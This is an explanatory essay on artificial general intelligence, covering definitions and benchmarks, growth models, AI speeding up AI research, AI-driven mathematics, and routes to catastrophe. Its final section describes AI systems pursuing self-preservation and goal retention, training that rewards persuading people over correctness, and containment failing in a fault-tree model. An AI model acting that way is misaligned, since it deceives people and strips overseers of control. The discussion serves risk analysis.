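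Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark covers "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

### Generality, with and without a required level

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because the LLMs of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity. People can lose language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics, but he finds no such clean separation between language and reasoning in LLMs.

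By this definition, all the leading models are AGI, and so were their weaker predecessors. The definition is close to the broad sense of the term in the 2017 and 2020 surveys, so the condition in Baum's statement, read literally, has probably been met for several years.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) added a second scale, for performance, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso. On this scale, the general systems of 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, the level below competent.

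Comparing AI with skilled adults makes the test much harder. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, so beating a randomly chosen person at programming proves little. Writing in early 2026, he listed tasks at which AI was still worse than almost everyone, including simple web navigation, projects that last more than a couple of days, and dealing with someone who is trying to cheat it. Models were also worse than children at Pokémon.

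Part of that list went out of date within months. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, and Astra can operate ordinary software fairly well. But nobody seems to have compared Astra with skilled adults across a representative range of tasks, so it is plausible but unproved that Astra is competent AGI. The research firm Forrester calls it competent, but by a lower standard, which only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision.

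According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues still divide breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. A scale like that has no natural point at which a system becomes AGI.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, which come from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and count for 10 per cent each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

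A simple total can hide such a gap, because a system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory would score 90 per cent despite forgetting everything it had learned from each conversation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a range of averages that penalise imbalance. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Across the range, GPT-5's score drops to about 24 per cent.

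Hendrycks and colleagues did not score Astra, which came out almost a year later. It would surely do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, since one of their tests is to infer unstated rules from feedback, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 requires. Its memory is harder to judge. Astra keeps written notes and summaries, and good notes can be enough to answer a question like "What did we discuss yesterday?" Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think long contexts and search tools hide the lack of a real long-term memory and will fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

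Brockman regards the method as a detail. He told Stratechery that letting a model write notes in a scratchpad had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues also define their tests by tasks, so if notes let a system remember reliably for months, the method does not seem to be a reason to disqualify it. According to Forrester, though, Astra still lost what it learned in the ARC games at the end of each run.

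Even a researcher who accepted this kind of definition would have trouble applying it today. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile of ten faculties, which compares a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking).

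### Economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". An employer would prefer such a system to a person for almost any job. Astra is well short of that. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents, and much valuable work is physical. Brockman's remark that "we're there" therefore does not fit his company's best-known definition.

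The definition of AGI once had legal consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an agreement of October 2025 gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, and an expert panel would have had to verify any declaration that it had. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery believed that AGI was no longer part of the agreement by the time Astra was released. The two companies had also reportedly considered treating a profit of $100 billion as the mark of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject financial measures of AGI because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

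### What the sceptics say is missing

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, focuses on how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency requirement on ARC Prize's games, needing fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. However, a set of puzzle games cannot establish that Astra can acquire any skill a human can.

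Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI, measures efficiency differently. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. Astra's results do not show efficiency in this sense, because ARC Prize counts moves in the game and leaves out what the model learned in training. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at the $12.78 or so that testers received per game. But Bach's criterion concerns the design of a mind more than its abilities. An expensive machine that could do everything people do would still change the world, though more slowly than a cheap one.

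Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. This objection is now hard to maintain in mathematics, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and OpenAI's internal model produced the proposed proof for Navier–Stokes. The objection is harder to test in other fields because, as Burnell and colleagues observe, researchers still disagree about how to measure creativity.

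*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, has the longest list of missing abilities, including persistent goals, long-horizon reasoning and reliability in unfamiliar situations. The three wrote it before Astra, in response to an essay in Nature arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. They describe an experiment in which LLMs and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating. When the evidence was thin, however, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently.

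Some of their objections are weaker now. They discounted AI's mathematical results partly because some of the problems it had solved were obscure, but the cycle double cover conjecture is not obscure. Results on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken the objection that models do well only on familiar material. Reliability remains a problem. OpenAI reports that Astra spends roughly 40 minutes on each OSWorld task, and it still fails more than a quarter of them. None of these benchmarks tests whether a system can pursue a goal of its own for months.

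Marcus also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. One is writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality, which very few people could do.

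### Which definitions today's models meet

| Definition | What it requires | Strongest public models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | An open-ended range of uses, at any level | Met since about 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | Plausible but unproved |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5; probably still not met, mainly because of memory |
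| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Better than people at most valuable work | Not met |
| Efficient learning (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Met for unfamiliar puzzle games only |

How much research counts as work on AGI depends on the definition. If generality is enough, LLMs already count as AGI, so everyone who improves one is working on AGI, and the share of conference papers on AGI is roughly the fifth to a quarter that concern language models. If AGI has to match people at nearly everything, most of those papers are at best steps towards it, and the share again depends on what researchers are aiming for.

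The choice of definition also changes the claim about impact. On the loose definition, AGI has been in use for over three years and has brought neither a catastrophe nor a solution to the world's problems, so its effects so far can be measured. On the stricter definitions, the claim is untested. Todd defends the human-level threshold by arguing that an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything they can would be more like adding workers.

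Enthusiasts and sceptics can both make the mistake of switching definitions of AGI partway through an argument. An enthusiast might count every LLM paper as AGI research, then credit that research with the effects of a machine that can do any job. A sceptic might accept that AGI arrived in 2023, see that little changed, and conclude that AGI by a stricter definition would be harmless too.

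## How could general AI change economic growth and science?

General AI could affect the economy far more than most narrow AI because companies could use it as workers as well as tools. If AI could do nearly all human work, including research, then in standard growth models world output could grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If AI only makes a small part of today's work cheaper, the gain may be about 1 per cent over ten years. So far, AI has transformed research in mathematics and has probably sped up AI research at one leading company, but most businesses have noticed little effect.

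### An expanding labour force

A narrow program that reads mammograms lets each radiologist screen more patients, but the hospital still needs people for everything else. Todd argues that AI able to do most jobs would be more like extra workers. Raising and training a doctor takes more than twenty years, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow.

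Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from a textbook equation for the output of an economy:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Doubling only the number of workers raises output by about 62 per cent, because 2^0.7 is 1.62. Doubling both workers and capital doubles output. Today a company can invest in more machines but cannot increase the number of people, so investment on its own brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI can replace people, L includes AI workers, and part of each year's output can pay for more of them.

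How fast the economy then grows depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 per year. In 2023 a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations:

3 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^18) = $15,000 per worker per year

In their model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If people save 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000, and the estimate is only just below it. At 30 per cent, the limit is about $27,000. Growth of 30 per cent a year would double the economy in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

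The $15,000 is the weakest number in this calculation, because it depends on the assumption that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does. If the software needed ten times as much computing power, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income to reach 30 per cent growth.

The same estimate of the brain's computing power suggests how large an AI workforce could be. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, about the same as the estimate for one brain. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, so by this estimate they matched the raw computing power of about 16 million brains. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would pass the equivalent of 165 million brains, about the size of the American labour force, within three more years. Nobody can yet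 use those chips to do the full range of human work, but if that became possible, a shortage of chips would not keep the AI workforce small for long.

### Research that pays for more research

A larger workforce makes more of what people already know how to make. New ideas raise what each worker can produce, and general AI could supply those too. Economists commonly describe the growth of ideas with an equation of this form:

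growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^φ

E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The consequences follow in four steps:

1. For growth to be steady, E^λ must rise as fast as A^φ. Ideas then grow at λ/φ times the growth rate of research effort.
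2. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as the value of λ/φ, an estimate for the whole American economy. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, ideas grow by about 1.3 per cent.
3. While people do the research, effort cannot outgrow the population for ever, so population growth eventually limits the growth of ideas.
4. If AI does the research, effort can grow as fast as output. Suppose that the economy doubles its spending on research and on machines, including AI workers. Twice the research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Twice the machines double what the economy can make with a given level of technology. Output therefore rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

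Because doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Scarce land or energy might keep twice the machines from producing twice as much. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, output is proportional to K^β, where K is the quantity of machines, and growth accelerates as long as β (beta) + 0.32 is greater than 1. Growth would therefore still accelerate with any β above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines would have to multiply output by more than about 1.6.

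Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two forms such an explosion could take. In one, the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at any given date. In the other, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Infinite output is impossible, so the economy would first run into some limit that the equation leaves out.

In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson argued that in the world economy until about 1900, roughly speaking, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra researchers. AI could restore the link, because a company with more money could build more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave a 30 per cent probability to growth above 30 per cent a year this century, assuming that somebody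 develops sufficiently advanced AI. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying economic models far outside the range of past experience.

Economic growth has mostly been steady in the past. *AI and Our Economic Future*, by Jones, one of the three economists who wrote the 2017 paper, notes that the American economy has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. This is good evidence that a powerful technology need not speed up growth, but it is weaker evidence about general AI, because electricity and computers helped researchers without replacing them. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate.

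### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper of 2024 that later appeared in the journal Economic Policy, he estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. He uses a result called Hulten's theorem, by which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. The calculation needs four numbers:

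- AI could affect tasks that make up about 19.9 per cent of the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would save about 27 per cent of the labour cost of each such task, judging by early experiments.
- Labour accounts for about 53.5 per cent of the total cost of those tasks.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66 per cent in total over the ten years. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that were easy to learn. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Other forecasters expected far larger effects from similar technology. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* reports that Goldman Sachs predicted a 7 per cent rise in world GDP over ten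 years.

General AI would chiefly overturn the first two numbers. They describe a technology that can help with a fifth of all work and is worth using for less than a quarter of that fifth, while AGI in the strict sense could by definition do nearly all cognitive work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI could affect 80 per cent of tasks, that companies used it for 80 per cent of those, and that it saved 70 per cent of the labour cost:

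0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.535 = 0.24

The gain is now 24 per cent, about 36 times as large. The result therefore depends heavily on the share of tasks, but 24 per cent is not a forecast, because Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for small changes.

The calculation also leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. As the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, Acemoglu distinguishes four: AI can take over tasks that people do now, help people with the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, and create new tasks. His total covers only the first two, so it excludes any new industry that a human or artificial scientist might use AI to invent. That was defensible for a ten-year estimate of the AI available in 2024, but it makes 0.66 per cent a poor guide to what AGI would do.

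### The steps that stay slow

Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because AI affects few tasks. Growth could also disappoint if AI took over most tasks but a few essential ones stayed slow. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, and that for one of those years the researchers can only wait to see how patients respond. Even if AI did everything else instantly, each drug would still take a year, so development would be ten times as fast and no faster. If AI speeds up the other nine tenths by a factor s, the formula is:

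total speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ s)

The table gives the total speed-up for processes with different shares of slow work.

| Share of the process that AI cannot speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If a tenth of the work stays slow, making the rest instant rather than a hundred times faster adds little. The formula assumes that the steps must happen one after another and that nobody can redesign the process. A company with many AI workers could develop a thousand drugs at once, each taking a year, but it would need a thousand groups of patients.

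Whole economies have bottlenecks too. Aghion and colleagues build on the economist William Baumol's idea that sectors where productivity rises quickly become cheap and make up less of total spending, while sectors that are hard to improve become relatively expensive. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones calls such tasks "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because most of the work people do isn't arithmetic.

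Weak links, the essential work that still needs humans, limit how much general AI could achieve, but the limit may be very high. If they held the economy to ten times its present output, people would still be much richer. A tenfold increase takes about 116 years at 2 per cent growth a year. If weak links made up half of all work, however, output could only double.

Running more copies of a model does not remove a bottleneck that the model cannot work on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical study from October 2026, criticises earlier growth models for measuring all research in a single unit, which hides this limit. Measured that way, a million copies of a system that can do half of a scientist's tasks look like a huge research staff, but they would finish their half very quickly and leave the other half to people. A more general system could therefore contribute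 to growth by doing tasks that extra copies of a narrower system cannot.

### How quickly people would use it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from changing how people and organisations work, which is slower still. Factories gained little from electric motors at first because owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people there will rightly demand evidence that a system is reliable.

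In one reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that people have adopted LLMs unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers' approval. AGI could also do some of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, it could study a company's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff. It could not so easily change a law or win a regulator's trust.

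AI could also have large effects before most companies adopt it, because an AI company can use its own models for research on the day it finishes training them. If that research quickly leads to much better models, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic benefits without slowing the progress of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of GDP than of what AI will be able to do.

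Business surveys so far support them. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, more than twice Acemoglu's figure for ten years.

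Software companies adopted AI early, but even there much of the gain in coding doesn't reach customers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of why. If coding originally made up about 36 per cent of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build and reviewing and testing the code. Developers may also have written code that nobody needed, which the formula ignores.

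### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement would remove some of these limits if AI could do all the research that leads to better AI. Even then, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, show that progress can fizzle out if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. In 1965, Good had thought that such AI would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

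They describe the process as a loop. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, the loop has to return more than went in:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of better algorithms on it at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make researchers at least roughly 15 per cent more productive.

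From what engineers report about their own work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

So AI has been adding to progress, but not enough to sustain an acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the 9 per cent seems to be rising. In their data, surveyed technical workers say AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about four times for its own staff. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

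The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would only halve. If code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, optimising it can at most double its speed. AI may be better at such optimisation, where a program can quickly test each attempt, than at designing a new kind of network, where a test may need a long and expensive training run.

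For the same reason, AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into research on algorithms, from the "broad" ones that the rest of the economy needs. Faster progress in narrow capabilities would probably also extend to mathematics and much of programming, because people can easily check the results. It might help far less with a job that depends on data nobody has collected.

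### What developers are reporting

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

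Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

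Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers catch up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The result still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

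Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
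3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because both are rough and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra adds that if the acceleration simply compounded, it would lead to superintelligence within about a year, but this extrapolates from one year of data. The same three steps suggest why the trend may not hold. Anthropic needed a roughly tenfold gain in labour to double its pace, and a second doubling would take a much larger gain unless computing power for experiments also grew faster.

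METR's finding is consistent with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing during the year METR studied, so progress could double without meeting the condition for an acceleration that continues when those inputs stop growing. Cunningham and one of the colleagues work at METR.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

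The gap between the two companies may be real, since Anthropic may have reorganised its research around AI more thoroughly. Measurement could also explain some of it. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. A moderate acceleration across the industry, with Anthropic ahead of the average, would fit most of these reports.

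### Mathematics as a test of AI in science

Mathematics gives a clearer picture of what AI can do for research, because a proof does not depend on a company's internal index. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than people had resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 working with internal Claude models.

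OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, for 42 per cent of the results. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than disprove conjectures.

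The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI succeeded on about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total comes to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years that such a problem might take. Unlike a university, which can hire only a few more mathematicians, OpenAI could set a model to work on thousands of problems at once, much as the growth models assume.

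However, mathematics has unusually few weak links. It needs no patients, telescopes or chemical supplies, and checking a proof takes far less time than finding one. The models that proved these theorems were general-purpose LLMs, so such models can also help a biologist read papers or plan an experiment, but the biologist must still wait for cells to grow. The results are strong evidence that AI can replace scarce human effort in finding ideas, but much weaker evidence about how quickly other sciences will advance.

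Even in mathematics, a new result may take years to affect anything else. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He still expected some of the ideas to become useful once people or AI systems understood them (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Anyone who then used one to design a drug or a battery would have to test that drug or battery in a laboratory.

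## How could general AI lead to catastrophe?

General AI could lead to catastrophe in three main ways. People could lose control of a system with the wrong goals, someone could use a system to cause enormous harm, or a small group could use one to take power and keep it. The evidence is strongest for misuse, which already does damage on a smaller scale. Laboratory tests and one serious incident have made loss of control more plausible since 2025, but nobody can reliably calculate how likely any of these catastrophes is.

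### Three routes

The argument about loss of control starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains that a highly capable system would not give up a goal such as calculating the digits of pi just because people find it pointless. Whatever its final goal, a few intermediate aims would usually help it, such as acquiring resources, improving itself, staying switched on and keeping its goal unchanged. If those aims conflict with what people want, a system much better than people at achieving its goals will probably prevail.

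A standard example is an AI whose only goal is to play good chess, and which hoards the world's resources to play better. Deep Blue's goal was just as narrow, but it could only choose chess moves, so it had no way to buy more computers or stop anybody from unplugging it. Generality matters on this route to catastrophe because it expands what the system can do, however narrow its goal.

An AI system can end up with a dangerous goal even if its developers did not choose one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes two ways in which training can go wrong. First, developers can reward an imperfect substitute for their real aim. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.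 Second, a system can learn something other than what its developers intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The mistake was harmless because this narrow agent could do nothing outside its game.

The second route is misuse, in which the AI does what its user wants. People who want to cause great harm usually lack some of the skills, time or helpers they need, and a general-purpose model could supply several of these at once. A translation program can help a fraudster write to victims abroad, but a general-purpose model can also research the victims, answer their questions and write the software. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use such models for scams, fraud and blackmail. The feared catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are far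 worse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. It is still unclear how much the practical difficulty of making a weapon would hold those novices back.

General AI could concentrate power without malfunctioning and without anyone committing an obvious crime. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. Face recognition makes a police force more effective, but the ruler still needs officers who are willing to make arrests. AI that could do nearly any job, and control enough robots or weapons, could replace the officers too. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a related worry from 2009, that countries would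 compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance". Their survey found no sign of such a programme in 2020.

### Six conditions for one kind of catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, broke down one version of the first route into a fault tree. Engineers use these diagrams, for example in nuclear power plants, to show which combinations of failures could cause an accident. In Barrett and Baum's scenario, a "seed" AI improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence, gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

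1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails. Containment includes limits on self-improvement, restrictions built into the system, and other AI systems that keep it in check.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals, perhaps because their theory is wrong, their code has an error, an adversary interferes or nobody tries.
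5. The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself. Some researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative, but Bostrom and others disagree.
6. Nobody deters the AI by convincing it that causing harm would be against its own interests.

The seed AI does not have to be general. Barrett and Baum include a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research. It would probably need to become more general before it could cause a catastrophe, because a program that could only do AI research would have trouble outmanoeuvring governments.

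They gave no probabilities, so the table uses invented ones to show how the calculation works. Each number is the probability that a condition holds if all those above it do, and the bottom row is the product of the six.

| Condition | Starting case | Safe goals are much easier | Seed AI is likelier and harder to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Somebody builds a seed AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
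| Containment fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| It does not find safe goals itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nobody deters it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Catastrophe** | **8%** | **0.8%** | **26%** |

Changing one or two numbers moves the result from under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. A single low number also lowers the whole product, however high the others are.

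Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried more considered numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They compared the views of Bostrom and Goertzel on containment and on the two conditions about goals, and for convenience set the other three probabilities to 1:

Bostrom: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51

Goertzel: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves to represent the two men's arguments. When they weighted each argument by how convincing they found it, they got about 0.25. They warned that this was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because it assumes that someone will certainly build a seed AI. If the chance of that were 0.1, their estimate would fall to 0.025.

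Long chains of conditions can make a catastrophe look either more or less likely than it is. Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all being true. An analyst who splits one step into several, and cautiously gives each a probability well below 1, can therefore make a catastrophe look less likely without learning anything new.

The opposite danger is to forget that the steps can share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to manage. If it is, containment and attempts to give it safe goals each fail with probability 0.9. If it is not, each fails with probability 0.1. On average each fails half the time, so a careless analyst would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25 per cent. But the true chance that both fail is much higher:

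0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

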